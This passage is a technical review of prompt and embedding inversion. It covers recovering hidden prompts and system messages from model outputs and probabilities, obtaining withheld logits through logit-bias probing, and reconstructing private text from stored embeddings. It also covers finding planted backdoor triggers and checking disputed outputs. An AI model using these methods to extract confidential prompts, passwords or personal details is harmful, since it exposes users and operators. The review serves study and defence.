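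When the answers also come from GPT-3.5, this is self-inversion in the strict sense, because the model that wrote the answers also proposes the prompts, with its weights unchanged. On those answers, Li and Klabjan report a cosine similarity 10.9% higher on average than output2prompt's. They give no exact-match rate, and their scores depend heavily on the embedding model. On their mixed set of 100 prompts, the same recovered prompts scored 90.1 with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2 with a newer one.

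The method did best on maths problems, because models tend to repeat the question while solving it, and worst on prompts that restrict the answer. One hidden prompt told the model to act as an artist who draws only in text characters and explains nothing. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat, and the method returned a request to draw that cat. That request would pass a forward check because it produces the same drawing, but it leaves out the instructions to use only text characters and explain nothing, which would apply to any other drawing too.

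Recovering one prompt takes about 230 queries with the other method and 64 with output2prompt, but generating the training data for output2prompt took 1.92 million queries. As a result, output2prompt uses fewer queries in total only after more than 11,000 prompts.

### Using the target model as the decoder

Inv2A, which Ye and colleagues published in November 2025, keeps a T5 encoder like output2prompt's but uses the target model as the decoder. The encoder reads the answer and produces a series of vectors, and a small extra layer converts these to the size of the target's token embeddings. The target takes the converted vectors and the embeddings of the answer as input and generates the prompt. Training changes only the encoder and the extra layer, which have about 113 million weights in total. The attacker still needs a copy of the target's weights, so the method can't be used on closed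 commercial models.

The design depends on two assumptions. *Source invariance* is the assumption that different answers to the same prompt share a meaning, so the encoder should map them to nearly the same vectors. The first stage of training enforces this by pulling together the vectors of answers to the same prompt and pushing apart those of answers to different prompts. *Cyclic invariance* is the assumption that the internal representations a model uses to produce an answer from a prompt can also be used to recover the prompt from the answer. The second stage strengthens this answer-to-prompt mapping by training on known pairs of answers and prompts.

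To test source invariance, Ye and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 20 prompts and measured how similar their vectors were. The average cosine similarity was 82 for the target's ordinary embeddings and 97 for the encoder's output. This is weak evidence, because an encoder that turned every text into the same vector would score 100. They would also need to show that answers to *different* prompts get less similar vectors, but they report no figure for that. Leaving out the first stage of training lowered exact match only from 6.65% to 6.35%.

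Ye and colleagues tested cyclic invariance on GPT-2, mainly by measuring the probability it assigned to a prompt placed after that prompt's answer. Replacing or shuffling words in the answers changed this probability sharply. Training GPT-2 further to answer prompts raised it, although that training only went from prompt to answer. They conclude that the model already contains an inverse. A simpler explanation is that a prompt and its answer share a subject and many words. A model that has learned to stay on topic will assign the prompt a higher probability after its own answer than after a garbled one, and training on instructions also teaches the model how instructions are worded.

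A better test is to replace the target with another model. When Ye and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2 as the decoder for answers written by Llama 2, exact match fell only from 6.65% to 6.55%, and BLEU from 35.2 to 33.4. If the target's weights held much special information about its own inverse, the scores should have fallen further. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a large pretrained model write the prompt, whether or not that model is the target. They also removed the encoder and trained a small set of weights added to the target, which gave an exact match of 3.9% and a BLEU score of 26.5.

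Inv2A still did better than the earlier methods. Given one answer per prompt, it recovered an average of 10.4% of user prompts exactly across eight datasets, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt. Given eight answers per system prompt, it recovered two out of 500 exactly (0.4%). The user-prompt figures may overstate performance, because Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the target model on examples from the same eight datasets so that its answers would follow the prompts more closely.

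The Inv2A paper also tests a kind of forward check. When a recovered prompt gives the observed answer a low probability, the target model rewrites the answer in several ways, Inv2A inverts each version, and the method keeps the prompt that makes the original answer most probable. This raised exact match from 6.65% to 7.05%.

### Training an inverse model on the target's own text

PTP (previous-token prediction), which Suhail and colleagues published in July 2026, trains a reverse model on text from the target instead of on general text. It works as follows:

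1. Give the target a single token from its vocabulary and let it continue until the text is 256 tokens long. Do this for every token. Qwen3-0.6B has about 150,000 of them, which makes 38 million tokens of text and takes about an hour on one A100 graphics processor.
2. Reverse the order of the tokens and train a model with random initial weights on the result, generating new text for each pass through the vocabulary.
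3. Take 400 ShareGPT prompts, let the target answer them, and train the inverse model further on the reversed prompts and answers.
4. Give the inverse model an answer and let it write the prompt, as with any reverse model.

The method needs only the text of a single answer from the target model, plus the model's tokeniser if the aim is to recover the exact tokens.

The text from the first step contains only what the target tends to write. The sampling considers only the five most probable tokens at each position, so an unusual phrase can't appear, apart from its first token, unless the target gives it a high probability. Unless the target tends to write the odd phrase about lighthouses from the earlier backdoor example, that phrase will probably never appear next to the insult in the text given to the inverse model.

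The 400 ShareGPT prompts supply a rough prior over what users ask. Suhail and colleagues regard this last stage as mostly a matter of formatting, but one of their results suggests it does more. The inverse model reached a BLEU score of 25.8 on ShareGPT after tuning on 30,000 prompts from the collection that Zhang and colleagues used, compared with 63.1 after tuning on 400 prompts from ShareGPT itself.

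They also found that training on the 400 prompts alone fails, which is unsurprising because the model starts from random weights and would have to learn English from 400 examples. A reverse model trained first on ordinary text and then on the same 400 prompts and answers would be a more useful comparison. Suhail and colleagues don't report one, so it is unclear how much PTP gains from learning on the target's text.

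### How well PTP recovers prompts

Suhail and colleagues compared the methods on 100 other ShareGPT prompts, with the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B as the target. They trained three versions of output2prompt, one on 30,000 general prompts, one on 400 ShareGPT prompts, and one on both. In the table, the first three columns of scores compare the recovered prompt with the original prompt. The last two compare the answer produced from the recovered prompt with the original answer.

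| Method | Prompt: exact match | Prompt: token F1 | Prompt: cosine | Answer: exact match | Answer: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 64.8 | 63.6 | 86.1 | 61.8 | 88.1 |
| output2prompt, both sets | 25.4 | 21.0 | 89.4 | 24.2 | 86.2 |
| output2prompt, general prompts | 19.7 | 15.5 | 87.7 | 17.7 | 83.8 |
| output2prompt, ShareGPT prompts | 19.9 | 16.1 | 87.0 | 17.2 | 70.6 |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | 0.6 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 3.3 | 88.8 |

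Token F1 is lower than exact match in every row, so the two scores can't both follow the usual definitions, even though Suhail and colleagues give those definitions in their appendix. The exact-match rate for 100 prompts should also be a whole number, but PTP's is 64.77.

Assuming the reported margins of error are standard errors, they suggest that Suhail and colleagues gave many prompts partial credit. If each of their 100 prompts scored either 0 or 100, an average of 25.4 would have a standard error of about 4.4, but they report 3.0. (Zhang and colleagues report 1.3 for their 21.1% on 1,000 prompts, which fits all-or-nothing scoring.) Suhail and colleagues' "exact match" may therefore be the share of positions at which the recovered prompt has the same token as the original. On that measure, one extra word at the start can ruin the score of an otherwise perfect prompt, because it shifts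 every later token out of place.

If so, a score of 64.8 doesn't mean that PTP recovered 65 out of 100 prompts word for word, though it probably recovered many of them that way. Its margin of 4.5 is close to the 4.8 that an all-or-nothing score would have, which is to be expected if most prompts came out either almost perfect or almost entirely wrong. So PTP's lead in recovering the exact wording looks real, but its size is uncertain.

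The test was also easy in some respects. The ShareGPT prompts were about 25 to 30 tokens long, or roughly 20 words, and the target model, with 0.6 billion parameters, is tiny by current standards. In one example that Suhail and colleagues print, the target continues the user's request before answering it, which reveals some of the prompt's wording. These conditions may help explain why output2prompt scored 25.4 here, when Zhang and colleagues found almost no exact matches on ShareGPT. They may have hurt Reverse Prompt Engineering, which depends on a model that can reason about the answers. Suhail and colleagues don't say which model they used for this. If it was the target, it had to do a job that Li and Klabjan gave to GPT-3.5.

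PTP's exact-match score was 35.1 on the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which wasn't trained as a chatbot, and 64.8 on the chat version. Suhail and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to invert. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 2, where output2prompt recovered 41.0% of prompts exactly from the base model and 21.1% from the chat model. The two tests used different prompts, targets and inverse models, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

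Changing the target model reduced performance even more. When the Qwen inverse model was given answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact match fell to 17. Cosine similarity fell only to 84, so the recovered prompts were usually still on the right subject. Part of the drop occurs because Llama and Qwen tokenise text differently.

### Feeding the recovered prompt back to the target

The last two columns of the table come from what Suhail and colleagues call a *closed-loop* test. They gave each recovered prompt to the target and compared the new answer with the original. This is a forward check that gives partial credit for similar answers.

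Whether it matters more to match the original prompt or the answer depends on the purpose. Somebody trying to steal a patient's details needs the words of the original prompt. Ye, Zhu and colleagues have this kind of theft in mind, so they reward their inverse model for matching the prompt and ignore the answer that the recovered prompt would produce. They add that answers to the same prompt can vary so much that rewarding matching answers would make training unstable.

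A developer studying a model's behaviour mainly needs prompts that cause that behaviour, and similar wording is a poor guide to whether a prompt will. For example, changing "coordinate" to "compare" in "Is it appropriate to coordinate pricing with competitors?" keeps nearly all the wording but asks about something quite different. "May rival firms agree on what to charge?" shares hardly a word with the original but should produce much the same advice. A comparison of prompts would favour the first version, while a closed-loop test should favour the second.

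The two kinds of score can rank methods very differently. Reverse Prompt Engineering recovered almost none of the original wording, but its prompts led to answers with a cosine similarity of 88.8 to the originals, about the same as PTP's 88.1. This makes sense because the method selects prompts by the answers they produce. However, its similarity score has a wide margin of 9.4 points, and its answers matched the wording of the originals much less closely than PTP's did, with a BLEU score of 14 against 65.

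PTP's closed-loop scores are less informative than they look. So many answers came back word for word that the target was apparently using greedy decoding. If so, an exactly recovered prompt always reproduces its answer, and the scores add information only about the other prompts. If about 60 of the 100 answers were identical to the originals, the other 40 must have had an average cosine similarity of about 70 for the overall average to be 88. The same calculation gives about 82 for the best version of output2prompt, so when PTP fails to find the exact prompt, its guess seems to be further off than output2prompt's.

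Two answers can also be similar overall without sharing the behaviour a developer cares about. In one of Suhail and colleagues' examples, the original prompt asked whether it is appropriate to coordinate pricing with competitors who sell the same product. The target's answer was that it can be, in certain contexts. This is dangerous advice, because such agreements are illegal in most countries. PTP produced a rambling question about a product that was "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier", and the target's answer to that was a set of tips on diversifying suppliers and analysing the market. Suhail and colleagues describe the two answers as closely aligned. Both are numbered lists of business advice, but the second doesn't endorse coordinating prices, so the recovered prompt wouldn't help a developer find out when the model gives that advice.

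## Recovering a prompt from next-token probabilities

It is much easier to recover a prompt from the probabilities a model gives to every possible first token of its answer than from only the token it chose. For example, a model might put nearly all the probability on "Bogota" when given either a question about the capital of Colombia or a crossword clue, but it might leave slightly more on "Lima" and "Quito" when given the clue.

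A full list of next-token probabilities can hold far more information than one sampled token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a sampled token carries at most 15 bits, while specifying an arbitrary 64-token prompt takes about 960. The full list, at 16 bits per probability, takes up 512,000 bits. Most of those bits are redundant, but the list still has more than enough capacity to encode the prompt.

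Morris and colleagues tested whether next-token probabilities retain information about the prompt by replacing one early word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages. They compared Llama 2's probabilities with and without the swap at increasing distances from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends mostly on the likely tokens, could fall almost to zero, but many bits of the stored probabilities still differed. The early word therefore still affected the probabilities, mainly those of very unlikely tokens. This makes the two prompts distinguishable, but it doesn't show that the word can be recovered from the probabilities.

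### Reading the probabilities with an encoder

Morris and colleagues trained a T5 model with 222 million parameters to recover the prompt from next-token probabilities. T5 expects a sequence of token embeddings, each a vector of 768 numbers, so they split the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities into 42 pieces of 768, padding the last with zeros. A small network converts each piece into a vector that the encoder treats as an embedding, and the decoder writes the prompt.

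The training set, Instructions-2M, has 2.33 million prompts from public collections, about 1.8 million of them from one called LaMini. On held-out prompts from the same mixture, with Llama-2-7B as the target, the inverter recovered 27% exactly, with a BLEU score of 59 and a token F1 of 78. With the chat version as the target, the figures were 23%, 58 and 76. Morris and colleagues also tried 20 hand-written requests for the hidden prompt. The best request, chosen after the results were known, recovered 36.5% of prompts from the base model, more than the inverter did, but none from the chat model.

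Exact recovery fell to about 10% on programming requests and 6% on Anthropic HH, a set of human-written prompts that includes many harmful ones. The inverter's guesses on HH averaged 39.5 tokens, while the real prompts averaged 17.9. It also often got details wrong. In a test with personal information inserted into prompts, it recovered up to 87% of countries but only about 6% of first names and under 2% of surnames. It kept the structure of a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* but changed the book to *The Catcher in the Rye*.

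### Getting probabilities that a company doesn't show

Morris and colleagues considered four levels of access: all the probabilities, only the top few, the probability of any token on request, and text alone. Many commercial interfaces fell between the last two, because they returned text but let the customer add a *logit bias*, a number that raises or lowers one token's logit.

An attacker can reconstruct the list with that setting alone. Suppose the temperature is zero and the model answers "Bogota", whose logit is 5 higher than that of "Lima". Adding 8 to the logit of "Lima" changes the answer to "Lima", adding only 4 leaves it as "Bogota", and adding 6 changes it to "Lima" again. Each query halves the range that contains the smallest bias that changes the answer, which is the gap between the two logits. At ten queries per token, inverting one prompt would take 320,000 queries for Llama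 2's vocabulary.

Collecting only the likely tokens saves queries but makes the recovered prompts less accurate. In a smaller experiment, the 1,000 most probable tokens held 98% of the probability on average, but an inverter that received only those had a BLEU score of 21.4, compared with 30.7 for the top 10,000 and 38.5 for the full list. Morris and colleagues conclude that the unlikely tokens carry a lot of the information, though the structure of the model's last layer suggests a different reading.

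### Why the list compresses without loss

The model computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state *h* by a fixed matrix *W*:

ℓ = W h

In Llama-2-7B, *h* has 4,096 numbers and *W* has 32,000 rows, one for each token. Whatever the prompt, the 32,000 logits lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace. Similarly, a point on a flat sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but two are enough to locate it on the sheet.

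An attacker sees probabilities instead of logits, but can remove the difference by subtraction. The log-probability of token *i* is its logit minus log Z, where Z is the softmax total, and log Z is the same for every token. So for any two tokens,

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

where wᵢ is row *i* of the matrix. With one token as the reference, 4,096 such differences give 4,096 linear equations in the 4,096 unknowns of *h*. If the equations are independent, they determine *h*, and *h* determines the other 27,903 probabilities. The attacker doesn't even need to know *W*, because the differences are themselves a fixed linear transformation of *h*, and an inverse model can learn to read them in that form.

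This gives nearly eight-to-one compression with no loss apart from rounding. It also means that the unlikely tokens hold no information that the others lack. About 4,100 well-chosen tokens of any kind are enough, so the top 10,000 should in principle have sufficed in the experiment above. The drop in BLEU score probably reflects the limits of that inverter more than a lack of information in the probabilities.

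In 2025, Nazir, Morris and three colleagues used this result to develop PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences). It selects tokens at random, taking 100 more than the hidden state's dimension because some tokens have nearly dependent rows in *W*. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of log-probabilities needed from 100,277 to roughly 4,600.

### Probabilities from several steps

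The saving makes it practical to use more of the answer. A model computes a new list of probabilities for every token it writes, but Morris and colleagues used only the first list. PILS compresses each list separately and gives T5 the resulting vectors in order. For two million training prompts at 16 steps each, the compressed data took up over 500 gigabytes, compared with the roughly four terabytes it would have taken uncompressed.

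The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered exactly from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The numbers after PILS are the step counts for training and testing. Output2prompt, the inverse model that takes the text of 64 answers as input, is included for comparison.

| Method | Instructions-2M | Programming requests | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, tuned version | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
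| output2prompt | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS, 1 and 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS, 16 and 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS, 16 and 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| PILS, 32 and 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

With a single step, PILS does about as well as the untuned version of the earlier inverter, which recovered 17.0%, 2.5% and 2.0%. The compression therefore seems to lose nothing important. The gains come from the extra steps. On programming requests, an inverter trained on 16 steps more than doubled its score when given 32.

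Nazir and Morris attribute much of this to echoing. When asked for a Python script to find the average of numbers in an array, Llama 2 begins by restating the request almost word for word, so the text itself contains most of the prompt. They found that a prompt word often became recoverable just as a related word appeared in the answer. For example, "afraid" became recoverable after the model wrote "fear". But "felt" became recoverable when the model wrote "have", which is harder to explain by echoing. They don't report an inverter that reads the same 32 or 64 tokens as plain text, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the probabilities.

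Newer training may make models harder to invert. With 16 training steps and 32 test steps, PILS recovered 45.4% of the Instructions-2M prompts from Llama 2 Chat but 32.6% from the newer Llama 3 Instruct.

### Hidden system messages

PILS was much worse at recovering system prompts than ordinary instructions. The researchers asked the target "Who are you?" and inverted the probabilities of its reply. The BLEU score was 7.7 on a public collection of role-playing prompts and 10.8 on prompts from the GPT Store, compared with 79.4 on ordinary instructions. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised token F1 from 38 to 51 on the role-playing prompts and from 34 to 44 on the GPT Store prompts, though the GPT Store test set had only 29 prompts.

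They suggest that chat training makes models less likely to reveal system messages. The mismatch in training data may matter as much, since the inverter was trained on short, mostly synthetic instructions, and they call for a large collection of real system prompts. One reply to "Who are you?" is also unlikely to touch on most of a long set of instructions.

Probabilities have a potential advantage over text in that they could reveal an instruction that hasn't been triggered. For example, the clause that turns a historical analyst into a futuristic technologist when the user types "CHANGE" hardly affects ordinary answers, but it should shift the probabilities slightly even when nobody has typed the word. A good enough inverter could therefore find the clause without triggering it, though nothing in the PILS results suggests that current inverters can.

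An inverter is also much less accurate on models other than the one it was trained on. The inverter trained on Llama-2-7B had a token F1 of 84 on Instructions-2M when applied to that model, but only 47 on the 13-billion-parameter version. On Mistral 7B, a model from another company, it scored 38, while output2prompt scored 61. Training a new inverter took about a week on four GPUs, which a developer could easily afford.

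### Searching for the exact prompt

An inverse model guesses a prompt based on the prompts it was trained on. Someone with the target's weights can instead search for a prompt that reproduces the observed probabilities, but it is hard to choose what the search should optimise. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars and colleagues searched for prompts that made the observed text more probable, starting from an inverse model's guesses and mutating them with a genetic algorithm. The search raised the share of prompts that made the text at least as likely as the original did from 72% to 83%, but it lowered the BLEU score against the originals from 19 to 15, which means the prompts became less similar to the ones it was meant to recover.

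In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars and colleagues change the objective. For a candidate prompt x′, they add up the distance *d* between its probabilities and the observed ones over every token of the output:

Φ(x′) = Σᵢ d( P(·|x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), P(·|x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

The original prompt x scores zero. Any other prompt should score above zero, because different prompts appear to give different hidden states. To score zero, a string must match the probabilities of all tokens, including those that didn't appear, so making the output very likely is not enough.

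Their algorithm, SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), looks for that zero. Gradients can't act on a choice between whole tokens, so SODA lets every position hold a weighted mixture of all of them. It works as follows:

1. Fix the length of the prompt and give every token equal weight at every position.
2. Run the model on the mixed embeddings, compare its probabilities with the observed ones, and use the gradient to adjust the weights. The adjustment rule is a modified form of Adam, a standard method that keeps running averages of past gradients.
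3. Shrink the adjusted values towards zero, which pulls the mixture back towards equal weights.
4. Take the heaviest token at each position and run the model on that actual prompt. If Φ is zero up to rounding, stop.
5. Otherwise repeat from step 2. Clear Adam's averages every 50 rounds, and restart from random values every 1,500.

The success rate depends heavily on steps 3 and 5. In the main test, it fell from 79.5% to 20.0% without the shrinking and to 44.2% without the resets.

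That test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and 10,000 input strings of one to ten random tokens. SODA received the full logits for one output token and recovered 79.5% of the strings exactly. The best earlier method recovered 19.7%, GCG 11.8% and a trained inverse model 3.9%. Random tokens are a hard case for an inverse model because they lack the patterns of ordinary prompts that it could otherwise use.

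SODA does better on ordinary language. It recovered 95.7% of short passages from stories like those the target model was trained on, and 87.6% of passages from Reddit. With 100 restarts, it recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens.

### Length, model size and missing logits

The average of 79.5% hides a steep decline with length. The table shows the percentage of random strings that SODA recovered from five models.

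| Target model | Vocabulary | 4 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 99.4 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2, 85M | 50,257 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 50,257 | 98.9 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 151,936 | 87.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 151,936 | 74.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Model size has no consistent effect on how hard a model is to invert. The two GPT-2 models are about equally easy despite an 18-fold difference in parameters, while the larger Qwen model is harder than the smaller one. A larger vocabulary seems to make the search harder, though the Qwen models differ from GPT-2 in other ways too. Each round takes more computation on a bigger model, and a full search on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, the largest model Skapars and colleagues tested, took about 25 minutes per prompt.

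SODA's success rate falls far more without the logits. With only 25 tokens of output text, it was 3.6% on the main test. For text, the objective adds up how far each observed token scores below the model's top choice, which assumes greedy decoding. If the top choice, "Lima", scores 0.5 and the observed token, "Bogota", scores 0.3, that step adds 0.2.

SODA could fail either because the output fits more than one prompt or because the search misses the right one, and tests on strings of one to three tokens separate these two reasons. With one token of output text, 98.2% of the prompts that SODA reported as matches were wrong, because many short strings lead to the same next word. With 25 tokens, 15.0% were wrong, and with 50 or 100 none were. So for strings this short, a long enough output identifies the prompt. SODA still found it only about 17% of the time with 100 tokens, so most of the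 failures came from the search. Adding just the top logit at each of the 100 positions raised the rate to 69%.

With the full logits, SODA returned no wrong matches. The single-token version of this test produced about 3,000 matches, so the true error rate on such strings is probably below 0.1%. SODA also returned no matches in tests with one to five tokens where it searched for a prompt of the wrong length.

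### Private details and planted triggers

Real prompts are longer than most of these. On 5,000 synthetic messages of 15 to 24 tokens containing personal information, SODA recovered none in full. It placed 139 private tokens correctly, less than 1% of those present, including nine from passwords. At that rate, an attacker would need the model's weights and a very large collection of logged outputs to benefit.

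The result on backdoors is more encouraging for defenders. Skapars and colleagues ran SODA on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model prepared for a 2023 contest in detecting planted triggers. It recovered six triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 rounds. One was "older filter then brands external", which makes the model write a command that overwrites a disk. An inverse model trained on ordinary prompts would be very unlikely to propose that string.

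However, the search started from the logits that the model produces after the trigger, which exist only if somebody has already used the trigger. The method suits a developer who has saved logits from an incident, but a developer testing a model before release can at most guess the text of the bad output. The experiment doesn't show that SODA could find a trigger from that guess.

### Checking a disputed output

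Inversion could also help settle whether a model produced a particular output. If somebody forged the insult attributed to the quiz model, *Was it Slander?* would call the complaint a *slander attack*. A developer can check such a complaint by finding a prompt that produces the insult or by showing that none exists.

If SODA finds a prompt that reproduces an output's logits, that is strong evidence that the model produced the output from that prompt. When only the text is available, a prompt that reproduces it is much weaker evidence, because the prompt may contain the sentence that the model repeats.

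Proving that no prompt produces a given text is harder still. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a model that samples could produce any text after any prompt, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. It is therefore more useful to ask how probable the text is after the prompts people actually send.

With logits or greedy decoding, a failed search is some evidence that no input of the length searched produced the output. Skapars and colleagues report that SODA finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 rounds. If it finds nothing, they conclude with 90% confidence that any input that produced the output was not four tokens long. But 90% is the chance of finding a four-token input if there is one, and the right conclusion also depends on how likely such an input was before the search. If it was 50% likely, a failed search lowers that to about 9%, close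 to the 10% their conclusion implies. If other evidence had already made it 90% likely, it is still 47% likely after the search fails.

When a search fails to find a longer prompt, that is almost no evidence that none exists. SODA recovers 0.2% of ten-token strings from the smaller GPT-2, so a failed search lowers the chance that such a prompt exists from, say, 50% to 49.95%. Most questions to a chatbot are longer than ten tokens, and the tester usually doesn't know the length and has to repeat the search for each possible length.

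### Identifying the model without the prompt

Identifying which model produced an output may not require recovering the prompt. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a stricter version of the subspace argument. Just before the final matrix, nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The matrix then stretches and rotates the sphere, so every list of logits from such a model lies on the surface of one high-dimensional ellipsoid, whose shape depends on the model's weights. To check a list, a verifier undoes the stretching and sees whether the result has the right length.

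They tested this check on outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. The model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The check could even distinguish a finished model from a version saved shortly before the end of its training.

Forging such a list without the weights appears to be very difficult. An attacker can work out the subspace from a few thousand outputs, but fitting the ellipsoid takes about *d*²/2 outputs, where *d* is the size of the hidden state. That is about 8.4 million when *d* is 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $150,000. Fitting the ellipsoid then takes time proportional to *d*⁶, and they estimate this would be thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They know of no faster method, but haven't proved that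 none exists.

A forger could still save genuine lists from different conversations and arrange them so that their top tokens spell out an insult. Each list would pass the check, but inversion could help detect the forgery because the later lists contain information about the text that came before them. If an inverter recovers something quite different from the supposed earlier text, somebody has probably spliced the record together.

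Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that would require companies to give their ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could settle a dispute without seeing the prompt or the rest of the model. The complainant would still need the log-probabilities. In October 2025, the team wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to give access to log-probabilities, but only for a few models and through workarounds.

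## Recovering text from embeddings and hidden states

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from its last hidden state, so that vector contains at least as much information about the prompt as the probabilities do. Companies rarely show hidden states to customers, but many store embeddings of whole texts, which search systems use to find documents close in meaning to a question. Some organisations keep only the vectors, assuming that nobody can turn them back into words.

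### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is wrong for short texts. Their method, vec2text, is for an attacker who has a stolen embedding e and can run the embedding model φ on any text. The attacker looks for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to e:

x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

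An attacker can't try every possible text, so vec2text uses two trained T5 models. The first writes a rough guess from the stolen vector alone. The second, the *corrector*, takes the stolen vector, the current guess, the guess's vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess. The attacker embeds the new guess and runs the corrector again, up to 50 times.

In one example, the hidden sentence was about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birthday and town, and its cosine similarity was 0.85. By the third round only a comma was missing, and the fourth guess was exact.

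With GTR-base, an open embedding model, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly after 50 rounds, using a beam search that kept several candidate texts at each round. With a single candidate, the rate was 40.6%, and the first guess alone never matched exactly.

Most of the success comes from the comparison step, which runs each guess through the embedding model and checks the result against the target embedding. In a separate test, a corrector given the embedding of each guess recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, while one given only the words recovered 4.2%. The starting guess hardly matters, since starting from the word "the" repeated 32 times worked almost as well as starting from the first model's guess.

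Longer texts were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 60.9% at 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81 tokens. An inexact reconstruction can still reveal a lot. Vec2text recovered 26% of clinical notes exactly from their embeddings, but it recovered 89% of the full names, which were invented and inserted into the notes for the test.

### Longer texts and other subjects

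In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran these experiments with the released models and got almost the same results, recovering 94% of texts at 32 tokens and 8.1% at 81. They also found that an inverter works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The OpenAI inverter trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts.

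Questions of about 16 tokens on subjects outside the training data were still recovered nearly perfectly, with a BLEU score of 95. The score for 128-token news articles was 7.9, about half the originally reported 14.5. Passwords are a different test because they have little meaning for an embedding to capture. Without any training on passwords, the OpenAI inverter recovered 36% of weak ones, such as "mafia4", and 4% of strong ones.

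In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes reported results for two commercial embedding models that the original study had not covered. They trained a vec2text inverter for each model and tested it on 800 texts of each kind, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

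| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

These rates are far below 92%, but the attack was much weaker because it made at most five corrections and kept only one candidate at a time. The inverters were also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, so the length mismatch that Seputis and colleagues found probably lowered the rates too. The figures are better evidence of what a limited attack can achieve than of how safe the newer models are.

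The health-related instructions may have been easiest because many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which an inverter can partly guess without the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not test an inverter without the vector, so it is unclear how much this helped.

### Inverting an unfamiliar embedding model

Vec2text needs a new inverter for every embedding model, and training one took up to two days on four graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that avoids this. An ordinary language model starts from the prompt "tell me a story" and suggests 30 possible next tokens at each step. ZSinvert embeds the partial texts and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. It then repeats the search with a prompt for sentences similar to the best result. A correction model combines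 the results into a final guess. This model needs training only once because it doesn't take embeddings as input.

ZSinvert recovers the gist of a text more than its wording. Its token F1 on web passages was between 50 and 60 across four embedding models. When the original said that removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450, the recovered text had the same height and price but a different sentence structure. On company emails, GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked information, but leaking *any* information about the original was enough to count, which is an easy criterion to meet.

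If the attacker can't run the embedding model freely but has some leaked texts with their vectors, a linear map may be enough. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, train a decoder to turn the vectors of their own embedding model into text. They then look for a matrix W that converts the unfamiliar model's vectors into their model's vectors:

W = E_V⁺ E_A

The rows of E_V are the unfamiliar model's vectors for the leaked texts, and the rows of E_A are their own model's vectors for the same texts. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution. With 1,000 leaked texts, the recovered text scored between 38 and 46 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The decoder scored only 54 on their own model's vectors, so most of the remaining error came from the decoder.

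Chen and colleagues also describe the attack as partly successful with a single leaked text, which gave a score of about 10. This claim is doubtful because random vectors score 7. With only one pair, the formula also turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the decoder gets almost no information about which text to recover.

An attacker may not know which embedding model a search system uses. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identify the model in *Embedding Inference Attack* by sending unusual queries, such as random letters, and comparing the documents returned with those each candidate model would retrieve. This works only if the documents are public and the right model is among the candidates.

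### Adding noise to the vectors

The simplest defence is to add random noise to an embedding before storing it. When Morris and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the vector, vec2text's BLEU score fell to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%. However, they had trained vec2text on clean vectors, and they pointed out that an attacker might adapt to the noise.

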